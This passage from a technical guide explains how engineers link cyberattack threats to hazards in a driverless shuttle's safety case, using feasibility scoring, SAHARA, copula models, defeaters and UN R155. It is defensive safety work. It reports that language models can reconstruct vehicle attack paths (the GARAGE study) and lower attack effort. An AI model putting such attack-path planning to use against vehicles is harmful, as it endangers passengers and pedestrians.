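In the standard's simplest example method, feasibility depends only on where the attacker has to be. It is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from nearby, low for one that needs local access and very low for one that needs physical access. The false approval arrives over a network, so its feasibility is now high and its risk value is 5. Either method would have complied with the standard.

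A third method borrows a formula from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U

V stands for the attacker's position, C for the complexity of the attack, P for the access rights needed and U for whether a user has to do something. Breier and Hou calculated that E can't exceed 0.91 for any attack that needs physical access, and anything up to 1.05 counts as very low. The formula therefore gives a well-protected chip and an unprotected one the same very low rating for these attacks.

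The points method can distinguish those two chips, but its results depend heavily on the analyst's assumptions. Breier and Hou rated four hardware attacks, varying who the attacker was and whether someone had already published the technique. Depending on these assumptions, one attack received every feasibility rating from very low to high. Prior publication alone could change a total by up to 16 points, while the medium band is only 6 points wide and the low band 5. Breier and Hou took their inputs from published attacks on real components but scored the attacks themselves.

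The score depends heavily on the scheme's tables. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) sets out the scales of EVITA, an older scheme from a European research project. EVITA gives 10 points for an attack that takes up to six months, where ISO/SAE 21434 gives 17. With EVITA's points, the false approval would score 19, which is in the middle band of both schemes.

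EVITA has two features that suit a fleet. Its severity scale has a separate top level for life-threatening or fatal injuries involving several vehicles, and its safety ratings take controllability into account. The resulting risk levels run from R0 to R7+, with R7+ for hazards that are unlikely to be acceptable. Abouelnaga and Jakobs worked through an example of an attack that shows drivers false speed limits. The harm was the same in every case, but the safety risk was R1, R2 or R5 depending on the attacker's route. They had no data on real attacks to check these levels against.

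### SAHARA: letting harm decide

Macher, Sporer and colleagues (2015) combined the HARA with the STRIDE threat categories in *SAHARA*, short for security-aware hazard and risk analysis. The analysts first do an ordinary HARA and then list the threats. They score each threat for the resources an attacker needs, the know-how required and the criticality of the result. The three scores give a security level, which helps the team decide how much protection to add.

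The method has a separate rule for which threats go to the safety team. As *Integrated Safety and Security Risk Assessment Methods* describes it, any threat with a criticality above 2 may violate a safety goal and goes on to further safety analysis. The resources and know-how an attacker would need do not affect this decision. A threat that could kill someone goes to the safety engineers even if the attack would take a team of experts a year.

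SAHARA's developers have applied it to an automotive system, and Cioroaica and colleagues included it in their comparison on a vehicle platoon. These trials show that analysts can use the method, but not that its scores predict which attacks happen. The rule also relies on the security team recognising the danger when they score criticality, and they might miss it for the interrupted remote link.

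### One score for hazards and threats

A manager choosing between fixing a hazard and fixing a threat may want to rate both on one scale. *The safety analysis of the in-vehicle control systems* (Piątek, 2024), a doctoral dissertation from Kraków, proposes a Weighted Safety Score for this purpose, with weights that differ between areas of automotive engineering. Piątek evaluated the score as part of a larger process on one case, a system that drives a car on motorways, and reports a potential saving of up to 66.5% in development effort. That figure is for the whole process, so it is not evidence that the score ranks risks correctly.

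Any score that averages severity and feasibility can hide the most important case here, an attack that is difficult but fatal. For example, if both are rated out of 5 and the score is their plain average (an illustration, not Piątek's formula), a fatal but difficult attack rated 5 and 1 scores 3, the same as a moderate attack of moderate difficulty. Someone reading only the combined score couldn't tell which attack might kill a passenger. A combined score can help to decide what to work on first, provided that the severity is shown next to it.

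### A probability model with dependence

Li, Liu and Li (2025), in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security*, went further and calculated probabilities. Their model has three parts.

**Attacks.** The rate of attempts grows over time as α·t^β. The chance that an attempt succeeds also grows, because the attacker learns:

p(t) = p₀ × (1 + N(t)^γ)

Here p₀ is the initial chance of success, N(t) is the number of attempts so far, and γ controls how much those attempts improve later ones. The researchers cap this learning in their experiments. Once the company issues a patch, both the rate of attempts and the chance of success decay exponentially.

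Random hardware failures follow a Weibull distribution, a standard curve in reliability engineering that can represent early faults, a steady failure rate or wear.

**Dependence.** A copula is a function that combines two separate probabilities into the probability that both events happen. One of the five that the researchers compared, the Frank copula, is:

C(u, v) = −(1/θ) × ln[1 + (e^(−θu) − 1)(e^(−θv) − 1) / (e^(−θ) − 1)]

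In this formula, u is the probability of a safety failure by a given time and v the probability of a security failure. The parameter θ sets how strongly the two go together. As θ approaches zero, the result approaches u × v, the ordinary formula for independent events. For components with a steady failure rate and a patch at time 48, Li and colleagues give these probabilities that both failures have happened by time 100:

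| θ | Probability of both failures |
|---|---|
| −2.5 (one makes the other less likely) | 2.6% |
| 0 (independent) | 6.1% |
| 2.5 (they tend to occur together) | 10.4% |

The highest result is four times the lowest, and θ is the only input that changed. Li and colleagues tested the model by simulation, with parameters they chose, and nobody has measured θ for a real vehicle. With the stated parameters, a new component would have only about a 0.1% chance of failing by time 100, and two failures together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The percentages therefore make sense only if the component is already well into its life or the two kinds of failure run on different timescales.

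A copula also leaves u and v unchanged, so it can alter how often the two failures coincide but can't represent an attack that causes additional failures. Li and colleagues add a second formula, with more factors to set, for such attacks. For the shuttle, the model is most useful for comparing options, such as patching after two days or after two weeks. Li and colleagues prove that the earlier patch gives a lower joint probability from then on, assuming that patches work.

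### Two ratings for the false approval

The shuttle's teams rate the false approval with the points method and with SAHARA's rule:

| | Points method | SAHARA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Effort and impact | Criticality only |
| Result | Very low feasibility, risk value 2 | Criticality above 2, because a head-on collision can kill |
| Usual next step | Retain the risk and close the entry | Send the threat to the safety team |

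The methods give different results because they inform different decisions. The points method helps the security team decide whether to spend more on protecting the link. SAHARA's rule determines whether the safety engineers need to know what the shuttle does when that protection fails. The teams can act on both results by leaving the link as it is for now and keeping H6 in the safety case.

The safety team then rates H6 as it would any other hazard. A head-on collision is S3, parked vans are an everyday event (E4) and nobody aboard can take over (C3), so H6 gets ASIL D. At that level, the shuttle can't rely on the approval alone. The team therefore requires the shuttle to edge out at walking pace after an approval until its own sensors can see past the van, and to stop if anything is coming. This protects passengers from a tired assistant's mistakes as well as from an attacker, and the team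 would not have required it if it had used only the points method.

### Setting a rating beside a numerical target

The shuttle's safety case also has to address the fatality rate that the European Commission suggests as an indicative criterion for market introduction, 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. The figure appears in a footnote to the Commission's approval rules for fully automated vehicles and is based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that these lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. The Commission did not change the figure when it amended the rules in March 2026.

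The target applies to all the hazards combined. The shuttle's calculated rate for H1 is 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour. If every such event killed one person, H1 alone would leave no allowance for H2 to H6.

For the fleet of 1,000 shuttles, which runs 4 million hours a year, the target allows 0.4 deaths a year. If one false approval causes a collision that kills ten people, that single attack uses up 25 years of the allowance. The fleet can therefore meet the target only if such an attack succeeds less than once in 25 years, and even then only if nothing else ever kills anyone. The team can state this condition without estimating how likely the attack is, and a reader can judge it.

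The team should therefore put three things side by side and not add them up:

- The calculated rate of deaths from accidental causes, compared with 10⁻⁷.
- For each severe threat, the number of deaths that one successful attack could cause, and how many years of the allowance that represents.
- The feasibility rating, with its date and the assumptions behind it.

Turning "very low" into a probability would be a mistake because the rating measures the effort an attack requires. ISO/SAE 21434's points table does not link 26 points to a number of attacks per year.

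Experience in service won't settle the question either. To show with 95% confidence that the death rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the fleet would have to run for about 30 million hours without a death, which would take seven and a half years. That record would be evidence only about accidents, not attacks.

### Whether attack likelihood should count

Some engineers would consider the likelihood of an attack when deciding whether a hazard is acceptable. Risk usually combines the severity of an outcome with its likelihood, and the European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a comparable manually driven vehicle. People accept buses although a passenger could attack the driver, because such attacks are rare. If likelihood were ignored, every function that could kill someone if an attacker controlled it would need the same attention, and most functions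 on a driverless vehicle fit that description. A company that protected all of them equally would have less money to protect the pedestrians its shuttles are most likely to hit.

The opposing view is that severity alone should decide which hazards stay in the safety case. The best argument for it is that feasibility ratings are unstable. The false approval is rated 2 or 5 depending on which of the standard's methods the team picks, even though both methods use the same severe impact. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) suggests a reason. Judging impact takes only a high-level understanding of the threat and of how people use the system, while feasibility depends on the details of a particular product. The FAA's rule against catastrophic single failures is a precedent from aviation, since it applies however unlikely the failure is.

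Much of the dispute disappears once the two decisions are separate. Whether a hazard stays in the safety case should depend on its severity. Keeping it there takes little effort, and the list stays readable because the shuttle's 15 safety-relevant threats lead to only six hazards. Removing a hazard because of a rating that may be wrong could lead to deaths, and nobody would review the decision because the entry would be gone.

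That does not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Somebody has to argue that H6 is under control, and if they can't cite the difficulty of the attack, they can only rely on what the shuttle does after the attack succeeds. This works for H6 because the shuttle can check the road itself. If a tampered update alters every computer on board, there may be no such check, and the safety case then has to rely on how difficult tampering is, which means considering likelihood again.

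Breier and Hou offer a sensible rule for those cases: the rating of a hardware step in an attack should not count a particular design's resistance until there is evidence for it. The shuttle's teams could apply the same rule to the update service by assuming that the attack is as easy as it would be against an unprotected design, and improving the rating only after tests of the actual protection.

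### How ratings go out of date

A feasibility rating reflects what attackers knew when it was made. Breier and Hou explain that the rating can change abruptly when an attack is published, because the first attacker may need months of preparation and the next one needs only the instructions. Smart card certifiers score the effort of discovering an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not. Czekster warns more generally that a threat model may be obsolete by the time an update to it is finished.

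AI speeds this up by reducing the time and skill an attack needs, which account for 23 of the false approval's 26 points. The time score covers both finding a weakness and working out how to use it. Language models are now good enough at finding weaknesses for researchers to track their progress, as *SoK* (2026) does for software vulnerability research. That review cites July 2026 work by the UK AI Security Institute on how far the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models on cyber tasks. That gap matters for a rating because it limits how long a skill remains confined to users of a few closely watched services.

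In vehicle security, *GARAGE* (2026) tested whether language models could work out the attack paths needed for a TARA. Even after the researchers removed all direct knowledge of the attacks from the material they supplied, the commercial models reconstructed valid paths, with an average score of 59 out of 100. The tests included Gemini 3.0 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. Checking whether a path would work on a particular vehicle still took an expert who knew the implementation. The study therefore shows that planning an attack has become easier, but gives less evidence about carrying one out.

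The scale exaggerates the effect. Elapsed time scores 17 points for up to six months but only 4 for up to one month, with no intermediate score. If AI cuts the work on the false approval from six months to one, the total falls from 26 to 13. The attack's feasibility then rises from very low to high, and the risk value from 2 to 5, even though the shuttle itself hasn't changed.

A team can find such fragile ratings in advance by lowering time and expertise by one level each and recalculating. Here is the result for the false approval and for a second invented threat, in which someone tampers with the monitor's wire to the brakes:

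| Threat | Points today | After lowering time and expertise | Risk value |
|---|---|---|---|
| False approval over the remote link | 17 + 6 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 26 | 4 + 3 + 3 + 0 + 0 = 10 | 2 → 5 |
| Tampering with the monitor's wire | 1 + 3 + 7 + 10 + 4 = 25 | 0 + 0 + 7 + 10 + 4 = 21 | 2 → 3 |

Both threats start with a risk value of 2, but only the wire's rating is fairly robust. Most of its points come from the attacker's need to reach the shuttle unnoticed and to obtain design information that the company keeps confidential. AI does little to make access easier, but it may make the design information easier to obtain. The false approval has no such protection, so the security team should reopen its rating now rather than wait for someone to demonstrate the attack.

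AI can also make re-rating less work. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* describes a tool that scores each step of an attack on the same five factors and combines the scores, so a company could re-rate its whole threat list after every major model release. An engineer would still have to check the results. The GARAGE researchers caution that output without formal grounding can't serve as auditable evidence of compliance, and if the model underrated an attack, the team would have a reason to close the entry again.

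## Writing and reviewing the safety argument

The shuttle's teams can look up any hazard in the interface record and find the threats linked to it and their ratings. A trace link shows that a threat could cause a hazard, but the safety case has to give the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, say that when engineers break a safety requirement into more detailed ones, they have to record the connection and justify that the detailed requirements preserve the intent of the original. The link between a tampered update and H1 also needs a justification. The safety argument must include a claim about what keeps the attack from hurting anyone, the evidence for that claim, and the reason the evidence is enough.

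### Where to put the security claims

The author can put these claims inside each hazard's argument, in a separate security case, or in a single case that covers both safety and security.

#### Inside each hazard's argument

Šurković, Hanić and colleagues, in *Incorporating Attacks Modeling into Safety Process*, did this for an autonomous quarry, where a fleet of unmanned electric carriers moves loads alongside machines such as wheel loaders. They started from an existing hazard list and looked for attacks that could cause the hazards on it. For a navigation and collision hazard, their argument runs roughly like this:

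- The quarry is acceptably safe to operate.
  - The designers have mitigated the navigation and collision hazard.
    - They have dealt with six failures that could lead to it, such as detecting an object too late or being unable to stop a machine in an emergency.
      - They have mitigated an attack that floods a vehicle's internal network and blocks genuine messages. Evidence: hardware isolation, authentication of messages, filtering of unauthenticated messages, and blocking of large numbers of messages.

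This layout lets a reader see every cause of a hazard in one place. It also shows that a single attack could cause all six failures, so the vehicle might lose its object detection and its emergency stop at the same time.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because it lists four defences but no results showing that they work. Authentication, for example, lets a computer reject a false message, but a flood of false messages could still crowd out the genuine ones. A reviewer would want a test showing that the vehicle still stops when the network is overloaded.

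The layout also leads to repetition. In their joint review, the teams found that the shuttle's update service could contribute to hazards H1 to H4. If the security team changes the service's defences once a month, someone has to check four arguments each time, or 48 checks a year.

#### In a separate security case

Here the safety case contains a claim such as "nobody can use one key, server or laptop to alter both computers", and the security case contains the argument and evidence for it. Weaknesses and attack paths stay in a document that few people have access to, and each team writes about its own field. Johnson and Kelly's Safety-Security Assurance Framework also keeps the two arguments separate and links them.

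Separation also makes changes easier. Netkachova and colleagues point out that safety certification favours designs that rarely change, while security needs frequent updates. The security team can replace one defence with another without changing the safety case, as long as the joining claim still holds.

The joining claim must name precisely the components it covers, the effect that the attacker must not achieve and the conditions under which it holds. A claim such as "the update service is secure" is too vague, because a security engineer might take it to mean that nobody outside the company can read the software, while the safety case needs the shuttle to run only approved software. At least one reviewer also needs access to both the safety case and the security case. Otherwise the safety case contains only a reference number in place of evidence, as it would if it cited a certificate.

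#### In one unified case

The aircraft gateway studied by Netkachova and colleagues comes close to this. They adapted the usual form of a safety case to include security and arranged the claims in three layers:

- **Policy and requirements.** A system-wide policy controls all communication between areas with different security levels.
- **Architecture.** All such communication passes through the gateway.
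- **Implementation.** The gateway's configuration contains no route around it, nobody has altered the software, and the gateway is running before any data passes.

The best reason to combine the cases is that conflicts between safety and security become visible in the top layer, before anyone has built anything. Netkachova and Bloomfield add that companies do not want to pay twice for assurance. For instance, one analysis of the source code can check for both safety faults and security weaknesses.

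However, a unified case needs authors who understand both safety and security, and the company has to restrict access to all of it or produce an edited version. It can also become very large, and Netkachova and colleagues warn that important details can get lost "in a sea of other details". They also leave it to future research to show that their lower-level claims form a complete set and together establish the top-level claim.

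#### Choosing between them

| | Inside each hazard's argument | Separate security case | One unified case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | All causes of a hazard in one place | Each team writes about what it knows | Conflicts are easy to see |
| Confidential details | Spread through the safety case | Stay in the security case | Limit who can read the whole case |
| When a defence changes | Check every hazard it affects | Check the joining claims | Check the layers above it |
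| Main weakness | Repetition | Vague joining claims | Size, and authors who need both skills |

This comparison is based on a few worked examples, not a trial of all three structures on the same system. The shuttle company chooses a separate security case but puts the joining claims inside each hazard's argument. The safety team can then see where H1 depends on security without reading how an attack would work. A company whose few engineers handle both safety and security might do better putting everything in the hazard arguments.

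### What SACE leaves out

SACE is one of the most detailed public guides to writing a safety case for an autonomous system. It has eight stages, from defining where the system will operate to verifying that it meets its safety requirements. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, an outline that engineers fill in for their own system. Hawkins and colleagues updated the guide in July 2026.

The SACE guidance does not mention security or attackers, nor does it list security among the subjects it excludes. A company could therefore follow every stage and produce a safety case that does not consider attacks. However, SACE is meant to supplement an existing safety process, and elsewhere the same York centre advises engineers to consider attacks throughout their safety work.

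SACE's way of describing hazards suits attacks well. A hazardous scenario combines what the vehicle is doing, the state of its surroundings and the decision it makes. In H6, the shuttle is waiting behind a parked van, a car is approaching, and the shuttle pulls out. Hawkins and colleagues leave the vehicle's mistaken belief out of the scenario because they treat it as a possible cause. The scenario is therefore the same whether a tired assistant or an attacker sent the wrong approval, and the security team can add causes without rewriting it.

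Other parts need more work:

- Hawkins and colleagues say that a monitor should be independent of the components it watches but "may take the same inputs". An attacker who falsifies a shared input can mislead both, as false satellite positions do with an aircraft's navigation and terrain warnings.
- SACE covers individual systems and does not explicitly consider the extra problems of several systems working together. The immobilised fleet (H4) would be easy to miss.
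- It covers only work done before the system enters service, although attackers can go on looking for weaknesses afterwards.

### The argument for H1, before and after

Netkachova and Bloomfield found that considering security requires changes to a significant portion of a safety case. They single out the supply chain, attacks after the system enters service and the independence of safety barriers. They also warn that defences weaken as attackers improve, which may shorten the useful life of equipment. Netkachova and colleagues also include threats to the evidence, since someone who can alter test records can make a false claim look well supported.

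The original argument for H1 was short:

- **Claim 1.1:** The risk that the shuttle fails to brake for a person in its path is acceptably low.
  - **Claim 1.1.1:** A separate collision monitor stops the shuttle in time if the main software misses the person. Evidence: track tests with dummies by day, at night and in rain.
  - **Claim 1.1.2:** The monitor and the main software will not fail from the same cause. Evidence: a review of the sensors, power supplies and code that they share.

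Suppose the company has since given the monitor its own signing key, its own update service and its own wire to the brakes. The new argument looks like this:

| Claim | Change | Evidence it now needs |
|---|---|---|
| **1.1** The risk that the shuttle fails to brake for a person in its path is acceptably low, whether the cause is an accident or a listed attack | Changed | The claims below, and the version of the threat list |
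| **1.1.1** The monitor stops the shuttle in time if the main software misses the person or someone has altered that software | Changed | The original track tests, plus simulations in which the main software gives dangerous commands |
| **1.1.2** No single accidental cause, and no single item that an attacker could control, disables both the monitor and the main software during one trip | Changed | The original review, plus a list of everything the two computers share |
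| **1.1.2.1** Nobody can use one key, server or laptop to alter both computers | New, supported by the security case | Tests that each computer rejects software meant for the other, and a check of where the keys are stored and what the laptops can change |
| **1.1.2.2** A wrong time signal does not disable both computers | New | A laboratory test with a wrong time |
| **1.1.2.3** The shuttle brakes for a person without lidar | New | Track tests on cameras alone |
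| **1.1.2.4** A weakness in the operating systems, which come from one supplier, cannot disable both computers | New, open | None yet |
| **1.1.3** Staff discover a disabled monitor within a day | New | Records of the daily dummy test, and a trial in which someone disables a monitor without telling the depot |
| **1.1.4** The company can stop the fleet quickly and safely if someone alters its software | New | A timed exercise that also checks whether ambulances can get through (H4) |

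None of the claims has stayed the same. The track tests and the review of shared parts are still useful, but each now supports only part of a claim.

Claim 1.1.2.4 has no evidence, so the company cannot yet assert claim 1.1. The company could move the monitor to a different operating system or argue that such a weakness would be very difficult to exploit. The second option is cheaper, but it makes pedestrians' safety on the route depend on a feasibility rating that may change suddenly.

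### Testing the effects of an attack

Engineers can support the new claim 1.1.1 by injecting the effects of an attack in simulation, without attacking the shuttle itself. For example, they can delete a pedestrian from the list sent to the planner or make the planner accelerate towards one. A single test covers every attack that has the same effect, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The results also reveal little about how to carry out an attack, so the safety team can include them in its own case.

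Such tests can expose assumptions that ordinary testing does not check. The monitor passed its track tests at up to 40 km/h, the highest speed at which the main software drives. If the monitor takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², the shuttle stops from 40 km/h in about 12 metres, before reaching a pedestrian who steps out 20 metres ahead. But altered software might ignore the speed limit. From 60 km/h, the shuttle needs about 25 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian even though the monitor works as designed. The monitor must therefore also enforce the speed limit, or the motor must be unable to exceed it.

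A simulation provides evidence about a model, and Netkachova and Bloomfield describe how engineers can justify applying that evidence to the real system. The engineers start with a claim about the real shuttle under the attacks it has to withstand. They then replace it with a claim about a simulated shuttle under simulated attacks. This is justified only if they can show that their models of the shuttle, its use and its surroundings are adequate for this purpose, and that the simulated attacks adequately represent the real ones. They can support this with validation tests, published research or outside experts. The flight simulator demonstration of a phone hijacking an airliner does not meet this requirement, because the simulator did not represent certified flight systems well enough.

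For the shuttle, the team could repeat a few of the simulated tests on a closed track and compare the stopping distances. Hawkins and colleagues also describe "in-the-loop" simulation, in which real components provide inputs to the simulation. Connecting the real monitor would show whether its software reacts as quickly as it does in the model.

The remaining weakness is the choice of effects. If the engineers delete pedestrians and falsify speeds separately but never together, they won't learn how the system responds to an attacker who does both.

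### A reviewer's procedure

*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) summarises the four stages of review set out in the standard for Goal Structuring Notation. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, then checks its structure for faults such as circular reasoning, then checks that the wording is complete and unambiguous, and finally judges whether the evidence is convincing. The stages get harder, and reviewers often run out of time before the last one. The safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of a case that long may comment on its presentation and never assess the argument.

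For attack-created hazards, the reviewer can get to the difficult questions sooner by following links:

1. **Have a fresh team look for missing hazards.** Do this first, before the team sees the existing list. Give its members a description of the shuttle, its route and the services it depends on, and ask what could hurt someone.
2. **Sample hazards and follow their links to the evidence.** Include every hazard that could kill someone. Open the test report itself and check that it covers the threat. For H2, the interface record cites track tests without false obstacles, which cannot show what happens when someone creates one.
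3. **Sample threats and follow their links back to the hazards.** Include threats that the security team has closed. Check that the harm in the threat is the same as the harm in the hazard.
4. **Look for certificates used as evidence.** Cross each one out and see whether the claim still has support.
5. **Challenge every independence claim.** Name something ordinary that both components might share, such as a maintenance laptop, and ask where the teams considered it.

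Hawkins and colleagues recommend an independent review by a qualified and experienced person as one way to validate a list of hazardous scenarios. They suggest that design reviews for a high-risk system may need people from another organisation. It would be sensible to draw the fresh team from another organisation too, because colleagues from the same company are likely to share assumptions about which attacks matter.

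The fresh team's results can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams have missed, with a formula that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose the shuttle's list has six hazards and the fresh team finds five, of which four are on the list. The estimated total is 6 × 5 ÷ 4 = 7.5. Together the teams have found seven different hazards, so there may be another. The formula assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the obvious hazards, so the true total is probably higher. With such small numbers, the estimate is useful mainly as a reason to keep looking.

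A reviewer can calculate the limits of sampling. In a large record where one link in ten is wrong, a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of containing at least one wrong link. If one in fifty is wrong, the chance is only 33%. If all 20 links are sound, the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 14% of the links in the record are wrong. That is little reassurance for a hazard that could kill someone, so the most severe hazards need a full check.

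A review can show that a claim has no evidence, that a link is wrong or that two supposedly independent components share a key. It can also give reasonable confidence that the documents match each other and the vehicle. It cannot show that the hazard list is complete or that nobody will find a new way to attack the shuttle, however many reviewers take part.

### Defeaters

When a reviewer finds a reason to doubt a claim, the safety case should record it as a defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. The shared signing key is a rebutting defeater for the original claim 1.1.2. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence does not support the claim, even if the claim is true. One example is that the review of shared parts considered only accidental causes.

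Searching for defeaters makes authors argue against their own case, which helps counter the habit of looking only for supporting evidence. To structure this search, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) reviewed 20 years of literature in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* and found that many papers with partial safety cases mentioned no defeaters. They ended up with six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on drones, and sorted the defeaters into seven broad categories.

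Several of their examples of faulty reasoning have obvious security equivalents. One is arguing from ignorance, such as concluding that a battery is healthy because it has never had a fault. A shuttle company does the same if it treats the absence of known attacks as evidence that its defences work. Another is appealing to the wrong authority, such as saying that NASA has certified a drone when NASA does not certify drone airframes. A cybersecurity certificate is a subtler case, because it may come from the right authority, but it covers the company's procedures and not the shuttle's brakes.

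The taxonomy is a useful checklist, but six arguments are too few to show which defeaters are most common in industry.

#### Recording a defeater

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, turned to how teams should document defeaters. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for good documentation and designed a card organised around the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. A card for the shuttle's open claim might look like this:

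| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | Claim 1.1.2.4: one weakness could disable both computers, because their operating systems come from the same supplier |
| Why? | The shuttle might then fail to brake for a pedestrian (H1) |
| Who? | The braking engineer and the update engineer |
| When? | At any time; review it whenever the supplier announces a weakness |
| Where? | Both computers on every shuttle |
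| How? | Move the monitor to a different operating system; no defence until then |
| Status | Open |

Gohar and colleagues completed two cards in detail and published twelve more, covering seven systems. They left user studies to future work, so it is not yet known whether the cards help reviewers find more problems.

A tidy card can still contain poor reasoning. In the drone example, disagreement between sensors delays the drone's evasive manoeuvres by more than 1.5 seconds. The card describes this as a breach of a 2-second limit, but a delay of 1.6 seconds would not breach that limit by itself. The card's main remedy is to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun, which does nothing about the radar clutter that the card also lists as a cause.

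The paper also warns of "defeater hacking", in which a team records many minor, easily resolved doubts and leaves out the serious ones. A safety case with 50 closed defeaters may then look more robust than one with five open ones. The reviewer can guard against this by comparing the cards with the fresh team's findings and reading the company's reasons for each defeater it dismissed.

### Language models as reviewers

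Finding defeaters by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to find them. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) examined 171 defeaters that Viger and colleagues had generated with a language model in 2024. The defeaters concerned two large safety cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Two safety experts had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 for how well it identified the flaw, the part of the case affected and the reason for concern.

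The experts often disagreed. Rohlinger and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The experts agreed on 42 of the 75 reasons given in the cruise control defeaters, or 56%. Chance alone would give 57%, so kappa was −0.024. The highest kappa for any part of either case was 0.442, which counts as moderate agreement.

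Despite these figures, both experts approved of most of the defeaters. One gave the top score to 55 of those 75 reasons and the other to 50, but they disagreed about which ones were weak. One expert's decision to dismiss a defeater therefore gives a company poor evidence that the defeater was unimportant.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to score defeaters automatically, using the ones the experts had agreed on. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference scores. The software could save experts from reading vague or badly written defeaters. But matching expert scores does not show that a defeater is true, and the defeaters experts agree on may be the easy ones to score. Rohlinger and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Graydon, which suggests that generic searches for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

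Yu and colleagues tested how well models review whole safety cases using the four stages from the Goal Structuring Notation standard. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash safety cases from healthcare, cars and computing. Most of the models reviewed fairly well, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. The models also reported problems that didn't exist and made comments too general to be useful, so the researchers concluded that people still have to refine the reviews. Much stronger models have come out since, so a company should test a current one before using these results to decide for or against using models as reviewers.

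Language models can also estimate how likely each defeater is to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) used them to do this for a safety case about the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks. The models rated all but one defeater as highly likely, though the researchers expected further work on the case to resolve most of them. The estimates for each defeater varied little, which the researchers regard as a strength. This consistency makes the method repeatable, but models that share a mistaken assumption will also give similar estimates.

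The shuttle company can measure how well a model reviews safety cases like the shuttle's by planting errors in a copy. An engineer might delete the link between the shared operating system supplier and claim 1.1.2, replace a test report with a certificate and link a threat to the wrong hazard. If the model finds six of ten planted errors, the company knows that the model can miss serious ones. The company can test human reviewers the same way. The copy should leave out the attack paths unless the model runs on computers that the company controls, so that the review doesn't send details of the shuttle's weaknesses to an outside supplier.

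## What approval rules require, and how to keep the links current

The shuttle also needs approval from an authority, which reviews the company against regulations. A regulation could require the company to link each threat to the specific hazard it could cause. Or it could require only a safety process and a security process, both of which the company had when it overlooked the doors.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Must the company link threats to particular hazards? |
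|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No 155 (vehicle cybersecurity) | In force | No, but it must consider whether an attack affects safe operation |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (fully automated vehicles) | In force, with amendments from March 2026 | No set form of link, but the safety analysis must cover cybersecurity threats |
| Draft UN Regulation No 185 (automated driving systems) | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | It must write a safety case; published summaries mention no such link |
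| Aviation security standards | Used to show compliance | In effect yes, because the severity of the failure condition sets the protection |

### UN Regulation No 155

Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), a manufacturer needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and a separate approval for each type of vehicle. To get a vehicle type approved, it must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment that covers the vehicle's parts, their interactions and any external systems. The authority can check whether the manufacturer considered every threat listed in the regulation's Annex 5, and must refuse approval if it didn't, but it can't check that the assessment is exhaustive.

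The manufacturer must also consider what an attack could lead to, and UNECE's first example is "Safe operation of vehicle affected". The application has to describe the risks, the defences and how the defences address the risks, so it must link threats to defences, but it doesn't have to refer to the hazard list. The shuttle's security team could comply by writing "safe operation affected" beside the false approval, even if the safety team never learned that the shuttle would pull out in front of a lorry.

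The authority's tests may not expose this gap either. UNECE has the authority test a sample of the defences, concentrating on risks that the manufacturer rated high, but the security team rated the false approval only 2 out of 5.

Annex 5 is also useful as a threat list that neither of the shuttle's teams wrote. It includes falsified charging voltage, charging power and battery temperature, which would have led the teams to the depot charger missing from both their lists. It also includes remotely unlocked cargo doors and an attack that stops a central server from providing services vehicles rely on. The teams can go through the annex line by line and ask what each threat would make the shuttle do. This takes little effort and gives some outside evidence for claim 1.2, that the hazard list is complete. The evidence is limited because the annex describes threats to vehicles in general and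 has little about driverless ones.

The rules require manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers, but not from companies that buy and run driverless vehicles, because those companies are customers. The UK raised this omission in April 2026 in a paper summarised in *UN R155* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs. The omission matters particularly for the shuttle. If its maker sold the fleet to a bus operator and someone broke into the operator's control room, false approvals would arrive from a genuine source. The UK wants manufacturers to identify such risks and tell operators what security their workstations need. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the UN's cybersecurity group decided in the summer that the UK's proposal on remote operation needed more work. The group did not discuss the subject at its September meeting, but invited members to consider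 a general refresh of Annex 5.

### The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles

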